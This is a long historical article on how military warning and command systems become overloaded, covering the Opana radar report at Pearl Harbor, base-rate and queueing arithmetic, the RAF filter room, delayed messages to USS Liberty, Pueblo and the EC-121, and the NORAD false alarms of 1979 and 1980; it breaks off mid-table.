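# Military commands overwhelmed by information, from Cold War missile warning to AI-assisted targeting

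## How warning and command systems work, and how they become overloaded

Military command and control means finding out what is happening, deciding what to do, and getting orders to the forces that will carry them out. For most of history commanders did this with scouts, messengers and maps. Over the past century armed forces have added radar, satellites, data networks and, more recently, artificial intelligence. A headquarters now receives far more reports, which people still have to judge. It is overloaded when more reports arrive than its staff can verify in the time they have. Since the 1960s overload has contributed, to varying degrees, to late orders, false warnings of nuclear attack, the shooting down of an airliner and of friendly aircraft, and air strikes that killed civilians.

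### From sensor to decision

In an interview with Ackerman in *Technology Aids, Hinders Command and Control*, Richard Macke, a retired admiral who led the US Pacific Command, described command as a loop of five actions: detect, analyse, decide, execute and monitor the result. Overload causes most of its harm in the first three.

When an aircraft approaches a coast, a radar sends out pulses and receives an echo. A computer compares the echo with earlier ones, discards whatever resembles birds or weather, and joins the remaining echoes into a track, a moving symbol with a position, a course and a speed. The software may add a label such as "unknown" or "hostile". In a command post, an officer picks out the track from the others on the screen and tries to work out what it is. A commander then decides whether to raise an alarm, send up fighters, open fire or wait.

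People can intervene at each of these points, but they have different evidence to work with. The radar operator can look at the raw echo and test the set for faults. The officer in the command post can check a second radar, look up flight plans, telephone another headquarters, or try IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange by which an aircraft identifies itself. The commander often gets little more than the label and can only ask what evidence supports it. A check counts as verification only if it uses evidence from another source. Macke similarly told Ackerman that a single contact from a single source was "not really credible", since he could fake one himself. Each further hit makes the contact more believable, but the command systems he had seen did not show this to their users.

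All of this has to fit into the decision window, the time between a report and the last moment when a decision about it can still matter. British planners in 1936 expected radar to give them about fifteen minutes' notice of a bomber raid. Officers in the American missile warning network, which uses satellites and radars to detect a nuclear attack, may have less.

### Signal and noise: the Opana radar report

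On 7 December 1941, a radar report passed along most of this route but led to no action. Two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were running a mobile radar set that had operated for about two weeks at Opana, on the northern tip of Oahu in Hawaii. Their scheduled practice ended at 7:00 a.m., but they left the set on so that Elliott could learn to use it. At 7:02, a large echo appeared about 137 miles away.

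Elliott later described the next quarter of an hour under oath, in the Joint Committee on Pearl Harbor Attack's *Testimony of George E. Elliott, Jr*. Working out the position took less than a minute, but persuading Lockard to report it took most of another seven or eight because Lockard considered the exercise over. Elliott then tried the direct line to the information center at Fort Shafter, where the Army meant to combine its radar reports, but nobody answered. He reached a switchboard operator on the administrative line, who said that nobody was around and that he did not know what to do. Two or three minutes later a lieutenant called back and told Lockard to forget it.

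The lieutenant was Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot, who gave his account to the first official inquiry soon after the attack (Roberts Commission, *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler*). He was the only officer present, and the enlisted plotters, who marked aircraft positions on the big map, had packed up their headsets and gone to breakfast. He had seen the board working once before, and agreed that he had very little idea of his duties. He guessed that the aircraft were B-17 bombers because he had heard a radio station playing in the small hours, so he said "don't worry about it" and told nobody. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* explains that a friend had told him the station played Hawaiian music without a break when bombers were flying in from the mainland, so that they could steer by it. A flight of B-17s was in fact due that morning.

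Tyler had about half an hour left to decide. He put his conversation at about 7:20, and the attack began at Wheeler Field at 7:50. The National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site* puts Elliott's call at 7:06, with the aircraft 113 miles out. Those figures cannot be quite right, because the aircraft would have covered 24 miles in four minutes, twice the speed of 180 miles an hour given in the same timeline. At 180 miles an hour they needed eight minutes, which fits Elliott's memory.

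There was enough time to telephone the bomber command or the Navy. But Tyler later explained, in a remark quoted by the National Park Service, that the center had no identification staff yet. The Navy also usually kept its movements secret from the Army. According to the National WWII Museum, every board that examined Tyler cleared him of negligence. But the Army's board also found that by assuming authority he "took responsibility" for what followed, as quoted in Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*.

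The standard explanation of the surprise at Pearl Harbor comes from *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at RAND, an American defence research institute. Before it was published, the Pentagon classified it for a time and she could not read her own work, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019). She uses "signal" for a piece of evidence that points to what the enemy is about to do, and "noise" for everything arriving with it that points elsewhere or nowhere. In passages that Zarate and Sokolski quote in *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), she argued that the United States had the relevant materials but lost them among "a plethora of irrelevant ones", and that there was good evidence at the time for all the wrong interpretations.

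The Opana echo fits the description. Tyler saw it as one more plot on a board that had shown aircraft around the islands all morning, and he had a harmless explanation that was partly true. The echo looks unmistakable now because everyone knows what made it.

Past noise also affects which warnings people believe. About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the destroyer *Ward* sank a submarine off the harbour and reported it. The duty officer at fleet headquarters sought verification instead of sounding a general alarm, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Three Missed Tactical Warnings That Could Have Made a Difference*. Admiral Bloch also received the message. He considered that it might be the start of an action but dismissed the thought because there had already been so many submarine contacts, according to a report printed in the hearings of the Joint Committee on Pearl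 Harbor Attack. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in a foreword to Wohlstetter's book, reproduced in part in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), that people cannot rise to an occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", and that by then it is usually too late.

Verification takes time. The fleet's duty officer checked a startling report, as a careful officer should, but ships could have gone to battle stations during that time.

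### False alarms, misses and rare events

A false alarm is a report of a threat that does not exist, and a miss is a real threat that nobody reports or recognises. Anyone who sets up a detector has to trade one against the other. With radar, for example, someone must decide how strong an echo has to be to count as an aircraft, but birds sometimes return strong echoes and aircraft sometimes return weak ones. Lowering the threshold means missing fewer aircraft but getting more false alarms from birds, and raising it does the opposite. Better evidence, unlike moving the threshold, can reduce both errors at once.

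How far to believe an alarm also depends on the base rate, meaning how often the reported event really happens, before anyone considers a particular report. Bayes' rule combines the two. In words: the probability that an attack is real, given a warning, is the share of all warnings that real attacks produce. In symbols, with A for an attack and W for a warning:

$$P(A \mid W) = \frac{P(W \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(W \mid A)\,P(A) + P(W \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

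Attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system can produce far more false alarms than true warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack comes on one day in 100,000, and that the system detects 99 attacks out of 100 and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 1,000. Over 100 million days, there would be 1,000 attacks, 990 true warnings and about 100,000 false ones. About 99 warnings in 100 would therefore be false.

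The table changes only the settings and keeps the same 1,000 attacks in 100 million days.

| Setting | Attacks missed | False alarms | Chance that a warning is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 10 | about 100,000 | about 1 in 100 |
| More sensitive threshold | 1 | about 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Two independent sensors must agree | about 20 | about 100 | about 9 in 10 |

The more sensitive setting assumes that the detector catches 999 attacks in 1,000 and gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 100. Operators would get three or four false alarms a year instead of about one every three years. Requiring two sensors to agree does far more to make an alarm believable, though the system would miss a few more attacks. This is the reason for dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors using different physical effects, such as infrared and radar, must agree before anyone believes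 a warning. The gain depends on the sensors failing independently. If both feed one faulty computer, the second alarm may add no evidence of an attack.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Pate-Cornell, 2015) models the warning decision as one in which an analyst sees some signals, updates the prior probabilities of the possible scenarios, and must either alert a superior now or wait to learn more. Tyler's guess was reasonable by this standard, because friendly flights were ordinary and Japan had never raided Hawaii. But he left out the consequences of each possible mistake. Bayes' rule gives only the probability of a disaster, and even a small probability can justify calling a superior.

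### The arithmetic of overload

A low threshold has another cost, which is the time of the people who check the reports. Let r be the number of reports that arrive each hour, t the time in hours that a proper check takes, and c the number of people able to do one. Then

$$\text{load} = \frac{rt}{c}$$

Suppose four reviewers each need ten minutes per report, so together they can check 24 an hour. If 20 reports arrive each hour, the load is about 83% of capacity and the reviewers keep up. If 30 arrive, the load is 125% of capacity and the backlog grows by six reports every hour. After five hours, 30 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait an hour and a quarter before anyone opens it.

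When the load is above 1, the backlog grows unless the reviewers do less checking or more reviewers are hired. Shortening each check from ten minutes to eight stops the backlog from growing but does not shrink it. The two minutes saved may well be the call to another source, since that is the slow part, and without it the check no longer verifies the report. The reviewers can also skip six of every 30 reports, or accept the machine's answer without checking it. Hiring avoids these compromises but is slow. In this example, a fifth reviewer would bring the load to exactly 1, and a sixth would bring it back to 0.83.

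A load below 1 doesn't guarantee timely verdicts either, because reports come in bursts. A staff with a manageable average load over the day can still be overloaded in a critical hour. For a single reviewer, with reports arriving at random and checks of randomly varying length, queueing theory gives the average time from arrival to verdict as t/(1 − load), where t is the average length of a check. If checks average ten minutes, that time is 20 minutes at a load of 0.5 and 100 minutes at 0.9. It exceeds a half-hour decision window once the load passes two thirds.

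The formula also shows why Fort Shafter was unusual. Tyler had only one significant report and half an hour to deal with it, but c, the number of people in the room who could verify a radar plot, was effectively zero. With nobody to verify reports, the system would have been overloaded at any arrival rate.

### What happens to the person who checks

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking or heeding contrary evidence, and researchers have studied it in experiments with pilots and other operators. A reviewer may do this for reasons other than laziness, such as having agreed with the software 200 times without regretting it, or facing a growing queue. The record of approvals looks the same whether the reviewer checked or just went along. Where most alarms are false, people can acquire the opposite habit, as Admiral Bloch did with reports of submarines, and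 dismiss a true alarm.

Military writers distinguish between automated systems with a human in the loop, where a person must approve each action, and those with a human on the loop, where the machine acts unless a person stops it. When people are overloaded in the first kind of system, reports wait for review, and the risk is responding late or missing a real threat. In the second kind, the machine also acts on reports that nobody has reviewed, so the risk is using force in response to a false alarm.

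Neither phrase indicates how good the person's judgement is. Someone who must approve every strike is still in the loop even with only twenty seconds for each and nothing to go on except the machine's own summary. The more demanding idea of meaningful human control therefore requires that people have the information, time and authority to refuse what a machine proposes. Tyler had the time but lacked the information, and he was unsure of his authority, telling the Roberts Commission that he "did not know what my duties were".

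### The British filter room, 1940

Fort Shafter had the outline of a system that already worked in Britain. By the summer of 1940, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Dowding System*, Britain had 20 long-range coastal radar stations and 30 more for low-flying aircraft. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of the Royal Air Force's Fighter Command, had found before the war that the number of sources was a bigger problem than the radar. The stations could not tell friend from enemy. They looked out to sea, so volunteer observers with binoculars had to follow everything that crossed the coast. Each station had its own errors, and two stations would put the same formation in different places. According to RAFFCA, an association for RAF fighter control, the reports were of little or no use in "raw" form.

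The solution was a room where staff worked out which radar sightings belonged to the same formation of aircraft. Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* traces it to a group that the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt set up in 1937 to work out how to report radar results as well as obtain them. By 1940 the room was at Bentley Priory, Dowding's headquarters outside London. Radar stations telephoned their sightings to it, and plotters dropped a coloured marker on a gridded map for each one. The colour changed every five minutes, following a special clock, so anyone could see which sightings were old. Other staff, called filterers, watched the markers build up. When they were confident that a cluster was a single formation, they put one wooden block in the middle of it, showing a track number and the estimated number and height of the aircraft.

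The filter room then passed only the block's number and position to the operations rooms, and each regional group headquarters rebuilt the part of the map that concerned it. The groups assigned targets to smaller sectors, whose controllers gave pilots instructions without the reasoning behind them. In the terms used above, the filter room cut r for everyone downstream by turning many contradictory reports into one, and it put trained people where the contradictions were still visible. A commander at group level who saw a track knew that someone had already compared it with reports from neighbouring stations.

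The RAF also had years to practise. In 1936 pilots at Biggin Hill began intercepting airliners and friendly bombers, assuming they would have fifteen minutes' warning. At one early trial Dowding was watching the displays for the attackers when he heard them pass overhead. By August 1939 he could report that his fighters tracked and intercepted daylight raids "with ease and regularity". Before the war, finding the enemy on 30 to 50 per cent of sorties was very good. According to figures published in 1941, when the government had a strong incentive to exaggerate them, the average during the Battle of Britain was around 90 per cent.

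The British also worked under easier conditions. *Strategic and Organizational Conditions for Success*, a scholarly chapter on the Battle of Britain, calls their system a well-managed solution to a "well-constrained problem". Raids came almost daily that summer, so most warnings of a large formation from across the Channel were true. Controllers learned within the hour whether they had been right, which gave them practice that people watching for a nuclear attack don't get.

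The filter room had its own limits. MiGFlug's *The Radar Net That Won the Battle of Britain*, a popular account, cites an operational research report from January 1940 that found the room overloaded, over-centralised and working to appallingly low standards. It is unclear whether the report was wrong or the staff had fixed the problems by the summer. A contributor to the forum thread *If the RAF had been defeated in the Battle of Britain* cites an archival file with a similar complaint: the radar chain had grown so quickly that the filterers were missing interceptions, and the new radar operators were less able than the old. These are weak sources for a damaging claim, but the RAF's later actions are consistent with it. Dowding resisted moving the filtering out to the groups until the Air Staff overruled him in October 1940. Cobseo, the confederation of British service charities, records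 that the single room could not cope as the network grew, and the group headquarters got their own filter rooms.

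## Late and lost messages in the American command network, 1967 to 1969

In 1940 Dowding's filter room took telephone reports from about fifty radar stations in one country. By 1967 an order from the Pentagon to a ship in the Mediterranean went by teletype through relay stations as far apart as Germany and Ethiopia, and some messages were sent to the Philippines by mistake. Clerks at each station read a message's routing code and sent it on. They had to keep up with the traffic but didn't have to judge whether the messages were true. In three emergencies between 1967 and 1969, urgent messages reached commanders hours late or not at all, only partly because of overload.

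### Message precedence

Senders marked every message with one of four precedence levels. The Joint Chiefs of Staff set a time limit of ten minutes for sending a flash message, 30 minutes for immediate, three hours for priority and six hours for routine (Pearson 2000, *The World Wide Military Command and Control System*). The Pentagon's communications centre sent messages with the highest precedence first, and those with equal precedence in the order they arrived.

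Sending urgent messages first protects them only while there are few of them. Suppose a station receives 50 per cent more traffic than it can send, a load of 1.5, and messages take an average of two minutes each to send. The average wait for an urgent message follows the same formula as for a single reviewer, t/(1 − load), but t is now the sending time and the load includes only urgent traffic. If senders mark a tenth of the traffic urgent, the urgent load is 0.15 and an urgent message waits a little over two minutes, even though the station's total backlog keeps growing. If they mark 60 per cent urgent, the urgent load is 0.9 and the wait is 20 minutes. At two thirds, the urgent load reaches 1 and the urgent messages form a growing backlog of their own. Each sender still gains by marking a message urgent, because a routine message may not go out at all.

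During the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours in June 1967, traffic at communications stations in the Mediterranean almost doubled in a week, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Report of the JCS Fact Finding Team* (1967). Senders raised the precedence of their messages to get them through. One operation order ran to 28 pages and went to 83 addressees. In six days the Navy's European headquarters in London received 610 messages from a civilian service that monitored foreign broadcasts, and 54 per cent of them had flash or immediate precedence.

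Congressional investigators later examined 452 flash and immediate messages about the crisis. *Attack on a Sigint Collector, the U.S.S. Liberty* (Gerhard and Millington, 1981), a declassified National Security Agency (NSA) history, reports that only 22 per cent of the flash messages and 30 per cent of the immediate messages met the official criteria. Senders had used "immediate" for messages about press conferences, the reassignment of enlisted men and the reorganisation of Army Reserve units.

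### USS Liberty, 8 June 1967

*Liberty* was an American ship that intercepted radio signals and was armed with four machine guns. When the Six-Day War began on 5 June 1967, the US Sixth Fleet ordered its ships to stay at least 100 nautical miles from the coasts of the countries at war. *Liberty* did not come under the fleet until 7 June, and its own orders allowed it to sail within 12.5 miles of Egypt and 6.5 miles of Israel.

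Headquarters were also wrong about the ship's position. Her daily position reports were sent at priority level and waited behind more urgent traffic, and clerks filed two of them without delivering them. The report of 7 June was sent at the higher immediate level and still took 15 hours and 28 minutes to reach the fleet's commander. Until it arrived, everyone assumed the ship was on schedule, but she was nearly a day ahead.

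At 22:30 Greenwich time on 7 June the Joint Chiefs ordered the *Liberty* to stay 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel. They marked the order priority, but the Pentagon's communications centre took more than 14 hours to send it. By then the Chiefs had replaced it. At 23:50 one of their duty officers had telephoned London to say the distance was now 100 miles. The table traces that instruction's route to the ship. It draws on the Joint Chiefs' report and on the 1971 review of military communications by a House Armed Services subcommittee, whose pages on the ship appear in NSA's *Remember the Liberty*.

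| Greenwich time | Time taken | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23:50–03:25 | 3 h 35 min | London waits for written proof of the telephoned order |
| 03:25–04:55 | 1 h 30 min | London passes the order to the Sixth Fleet by teletype, in poor radio conditions |
| 04:55–09:17 | 4 h 22 min | Fleet staff draft an order to the ship and wait for a senior officer to release it |
| 09:17–10:35 | 1 h 18 min | The order waits on the flagship behind one flash and seven immediate messages |
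| 10:35–12:00 | 1 h 25 min | Relay stations carry it to the Army station at Asmara, in Ethiopia |
| 12:00–15:10 | 3 h 10 min | The Army station sends it to Greece by mistake, and Greece sends it back |
| 15:10–15:25 | 15 min | The Navy station at Asmara puts it on the broadcast that the ship copies |

Israeli aircraft and then torpedo boats attacked *Liberty*, starting at 12:10, and killed 34 people aboard. Israel apologised and called the attack a mistake, which some survivors dispute.

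The Joint Chiefs released their written order at 01:10, marked immediate. A Pentagon clerk saw a task force among the addressees and gave *Liberty*'s copy a routing code for the Philippines, because most messages for Navy ships at sea went to the Pacific. The station there noticed the error within an hour and redirected the message to Morocco, but it passed through the Pentagon again, where someone misread the code and sent it to NSA in Maryland, where staff filed it.

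The American headquarters in Germany sent its own version by two routes. A relay station lost one copy. The other went out on the ship's broadcast at 10:59, more than an hour before the attack, but it was only an instruction to act on the Joint Chiefs' message, which *Liberty* did not have. The House subcommittee called the episode "one of the most incredible failures of communications" in the Defense Department's history.

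*Liberty* needed the order by about 07:00 to be 100 miles out when the first aircraft arrived, though a shorter move might also have saved her. She was about 13 miles from the coastal town of El Arish and had recently been making 16.5 knots, so the move would have taken more than five hours. The Sixth Fleet had the order before 05:00. Its staff had a draft ready by 06:30, but the officer who had to release it was busy with a press briefing, which the Secretary of Defense had ordered to rebut claims that the fleet was helping Israel. The fleet could also have used a voice radio circuit, and the subcommittee criticised its commander for choosing the ordinary message system.

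The queue on the flagship accounts for only 78 minutes of the message's journey of more than fifteen and a half hours. Congestion did further harm by slowing verification. London's rule was to act on a junior officer's telephone call only with evidence that a written order existed. The written order waited an hour and a half at the Pentagon and reached London at 03:12. London had meanwhile asked the headquarters in Germany for the order's reference number, but the duty officers there thought London was already acting and did nothing for three hours.

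### USS Pueblo and the EC-121

The United States also had a separate channel for its most urgent intelligence. In 1953, such a report took at least five or six hours to handle, according to a declassified NSA history. In 1958, President Eisenhower accepted the goal of having such reports reach him within ten minutes, in messages known as CRITICs.

On 23 January 1968 North Korean vessels surrounded USS *Pueblo*, another intelligence ship. Her captain sent a flash message at 03:50 Greenwich time and a second at 04:18, as the North Koreans prepared to board. Pearson, who takes most of his times from the 1971 House review, shows that the general military network delivered the second message to the Joint Chiefs at 05:57 and the first at 06:24. The second also went as a CRITIC, which reached the Pentagon at 04:39, but by his account the boarding party was on the ship by 04:37.

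The first message spent 47 minutes at the Navy's headquarters in Japan while staff decided what to do and reworded it so that it could leave intelligence channels. That part of the delay had little to do with message volume. The general network then took more than an hour to carry the message to Washington.

Beiden (1970), in *Crisis Conferencing and the Pueblo Case*, argued that the ship lost her chance of help because of these delays. He calculated that more than 40 armed aircraft could have responded if their commanders had known of the emergency within 75 minutes of the first message. Word reached the carrier *Enterprise* 15 minutes too late and a Marine air group in Japan the next day. But the crew would have been prisoners before any aircraft arrived, and it isn't obvious how the pilots could have helped them.

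On 15 April 1969, North Korean fighters shot down a US Navy EC-121 reconnaissance aircraft, killing all 31 people aboard. A listening station in South Korea had been following the flight and issued four reports.

| Report | Issued | Precedence | Reached the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korean fighters are reacting to the flight | 04:45 | Immediate | about 06:15 |
| Fighters are approaching it | 05:03 | Immediate | 08:07 |
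| It has disappeared from radar | 05:20 | Flash | 05:58 |
| It has probably been shot down | 05:44 | CRITIC | 05:54 |

The Pentagon heard of the probable loss before it heard that fighters were in the air. Both immediate messages missed their 30-minute limit, one by more than two and a half hours. Pearson attributes the delays to officials along the way who did not want to vouch for a shootdown while any doubt remained.

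None of this affected the crew, because they were shot down too soon for a report to Washington to help. *Remembering the Crew of EC-121 Beggar Shadow* (2026), from Station HYPO, a site on the history of naval codebreaking, puts the ground station's radio warning to the aircraft at 04:46 and the shootdown at 04:47. The hour before the CRITIC was also spent partly on checking whether the aircraft had been lost. Pilots who broke off a mission often dropped below radar cover to hide, so a vanished track did not prove a loss, and the ground station kept trying to reach the aircraft by radio.

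### Van Creveld's argument from Vietnam

In *Command in War* (1985), the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld argued that American headquarters in Vietnam created much of the demand for information that swamped them. Their forces had become so specialised that even a small operation needed many units to coordinate. Coordination required reports, the Army bought radios and computers to carry them, and commanders who could now get details from far away asked for more. He describes a company commander in a firefight with his battalion commander circling overhead in a helicopter, the brigade commander above that and the division commander higher still. Each wanted the man on the ground to tune to his frequency and explain what was going on.

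Van Creveld thought that an organisation could deal with uncertainty either by processing more information or by arranging its work so that it needed less. He preferred the second approach, in which commanders should give self-contained units a task and the means to do it, leave them as many decisions as possible, and personally examine the few things that matter most. *Network Centric Warfare, Command, and the Nature of War* (Smith, 2010) explains that later theorists of "network-centric" warfare also wanted to push decisions downwards, but expected to do it by sharing much more information.

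*Liberty* is his best case of the three. The Joint Chiefs were deciding from across the Atlantic how far a single ship should stay from shore, and a standing rule that unarmed or lightly armed ships leave a new war zone would have required no message. The fleet's commander, Vice Admiral William Martin, had permission to change her schedule for safety once she joined the fleet, but he did not use it, and he did not fully know her mission. It is hard to say whether more freedom would have saved her. The Joint Chiefs of Staff team recorded him as saying that with full control he would have reconsidered her position on 5 June, and also that he would have put her in the same place.

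The *Pueblo* case fits the theory less well. The Air Force general responsible for the region already had the authority to launch aircraft, subject to recall, but his nearest suitable ones were too far away to arrive before dark. Central control also has a good justification in a crisis like this, because a local commander with less information may decide quickly and start a war. Beiden recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 the Secretary of Defense demanded to speak directly to the captain of a destroyer about to intercept a ship, because the captain could not know how the talks with Moscow stood. The EC-121 case hardly tests the theory, since the only message that could have saved the crew went straight from the listening station to the aircraft.

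A more basic objection to the overload explanation is that many of these failures were clerical. A clerk who assumed that a task force was in the Pacific would make the same mistake when there were few messages. After the EC-121 was lost, the American commander in Korea had nearly the opposite problem to overload because, according to an Air Force history reproduced in Station HYPO's *Democracy is the worst form of government, except for All other* (2023), staff repeatedly left him off messages that he needed.

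The objection is right about where the errors came from, but load affects how many errors occur and how long they go uncorrected. The Joint Chiefs' team found communications centres below their authorised strength and staffed by inexperienced clerks. One centre had been on compressed shifts for 14 months. The station in Germany that lost a message blamed heavy traffic and too few qualified staff. Once the Philippines station caught the first routing error, correcting it took less than an hour. On a quiet network, a message to *Liberty* would probably still have been misrouted, but with several other copies on the way, one of them might well have arrived in time.

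### Remedies and the WWMCCS

The Joint Chiefs' team made 17 recommendations, including machines to assign routing codes, circuits reserved for command, satellite terminals on ships, and staff who could steer traffic around congested stations. To address the delay in London, the team recommended giving duty officers clear authority to issue orders by telephone, with authentication if necessary. The team had complained about inflated precedence, but most of its remedies concerned equipment, staffing and lines of authority. Beiden proposed conference calls linking everyone from the White House to the ship. In an experiment he cites, 12 people solved a problem within minutes in one conference call, but took two to three hours and about 120 calls when they telephoned each other separately.

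In 1969 a House subcommittee chaired by Otis Pike charged that poor command and communications sometimes left American forces impotent in sudden emergencies, Time reported. Pearson counts the three incidents among the failures of the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, or WWMCCS, the Pentagon's collective name for the sensors, command posts, computers and communications that served national leaders. The system dated from the early 1960s, and by the later 1960s it had 158 computer systems at 81 sites, programmed in 32 languages. In January 1966, before any of the incidents, the Pentagon had formally begun a project to give it new computers. In November 1969 the Deputy Secretary of Defense approved the purchase of at least 34 standard computers, in the hope that the sites could eventually exchange data.

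Even with the new machines, the services kept much of the power to define what WWMCCS needed, and Pearson describes the result as a loose federation. By the late 1970s the Pentagon was worried enough about the system to bring in some 30 academics, including anthropologists, to suggest how to make it work.

In 1981 Reuters obtained a draft report on WWMCCS by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. Hanson, in *U.S. early warning system 'a $15 billion bungle'*, quotes the draft's conclusion that in a crisis "the system fails because data and information traffic is at its peak". The auditors thought the Pentagon had bought the wrong computers, which the missile-warning command NORAD also had to use. Officials told Hanson that WWMCCS had failed in every military crisis of the previous decade, though the draft gave few details. The Pentagon called the criticism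 exaggerated.

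## The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

In October 1960 an American missile warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the warning system reported them as a missile attack. Staff soon realised that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. A radar pulse takes about two and a half seconds to reach the moon and come back, far longer than it would take to return from any missile within range.

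By the late 1970s the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States and Canada run jointly, had joined its radars, satellites and computers into one network. Unlike the teletype relays that failed *Liberty*, the network could warn several headquarters of an attack almost at once, but errors could spread just as fast. Between November 1979 and June 1980 it falsely displayed large Soviet missile attacks on four separate days.

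### The sensors, computers and command posts

After the last of these alarms, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes how the network worked. Infrared satellites detected the hot exhaust of a rising missile, and ground radars then tracked the missile itself, an arrangement known as dual phenomenology.

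The sensors would also detect a real attack in a predictable order. Satellites would detect the launches first. The Pave Paws radars on the coasts would detect missiles from submarines within minutes, and the long-range radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) would detect land-based missiles several minutes later. A radar known as PARCS would detect them last, on their way down. In June 1978 a computer mistake caused a false warning from PARCS, which led to a seven-minute conference call. In *Daily Report Item* (1978), Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, wrote that he had considered an attack very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS came so late in the sequence.

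A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one launched from a submarine could take much less. Submarine missiles could also destroy many of the radars and command posts, so officers had to plan on the full system working for only a short time.

Four command posts watched for an attack. NORAD's was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, had one in Nebraska, and the Pentagon had the National Military Command Center and an alternate in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data directly to all four. The other radars, including BMEWS, reported only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis of a submarine missile attack with the direct data, but saw BMEWS data only through NORAD's analysis.

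NORAD processed all this on a system called 427M, which had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had directed NORAD in 1970 to use the standard WWMCCS computers, whose software was not designed for real-time work. NORAD put off 49 missile warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity. It was also developing and testing software on the same system it used for missile warning. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD staff told Senator Hart in a briefing that they had recognised the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but the request had failed for "lack of funds".

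### The three levels of conference

The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and other hot or bright events in the atmosphere and on the ground could look like one. When data were doubtful, the duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference to compare their data. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and they could take first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would add the president, but nobody had convened one by the time the senators reported in October 1980.

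Hart and Goldwater counted the display conferences over 18 months.

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |
| Total | 3,703 | 147 |

The routine conferences dealt with harmless events and changes to the sensors. They averaged about four a day in 1979 and twelve a day in early 1980. None of the 147 possible threats was an attack.

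At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit and indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The Pentagon put Colonel Odom on a threat assessment call. Odom noted in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the rules required the duty officer to use a higher-level call, NUCFLASH, which included the Secretary of Defense. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom called the experience "chilling" and wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

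The next such launch report involved real missiles. On the evening of 14 March 1980 in Washington (15 March GMT), Soviet submarines fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. The computers drew a "fan" of places where one of them might land, which included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the conference ended after five minutes, when the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east.

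Sources disagree about how many threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980. Hart and Goldwater list four, on 3 October and 9 November 1979 and on 15 March and 3 June 1980. GAO adds a fifth, on 6 June 1980. Four is almost certainly right. Odom wrote on 6 June, in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), that the Pentagon had kept that day's alarm from reaching the level of a threat assessment conference, and NORAD's chronology records only a display conference. GAO also made an error about the March alarm, blaming it on the West Coast radar after correctly linking that radar to the October alarm.

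### 9 November 1979

The November alarm began during a test on NORAD's computers, when output from software simulating a mass Soviet attack passed into the live warning display. The system automatically sent the same picture to SAC and the Pentagon.

Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the incident to President Jimmy Carter in a memo that Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the alarm was false, so they began the normal alerting and checking procedures. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference. In less than a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies in the data they received directly from the sensors. NORAD's staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. Their screen showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, but the radars and satellites were working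 normally and had detected no missiles or launches. By Brown's account, the conference correctly dismissed the threat less than six minutes after the first alarm.

Meanwhile, NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war, also took off, without the president or the Secretary of Defense on board.

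Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test data had reached the warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. In March 1980 General James Hartinger, then the commander, was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, but he wrote that "stringent safeguards" now prevented a repeat.

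Brown's account of that day conflicts with a later National Security Archive document release, the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), and Kimball's *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019).

| Question | Brown's memo to Carter | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| What did people conclude, and when? | No attack, in under six minutes | National Security Archive: NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. Air Force Historical Foundation: NORAD concluded after eight minutes that no attack was under way |
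| How many missiles appeared? | More than 200 from submarines | National Security Archive: 1,400 ballistic missiles |
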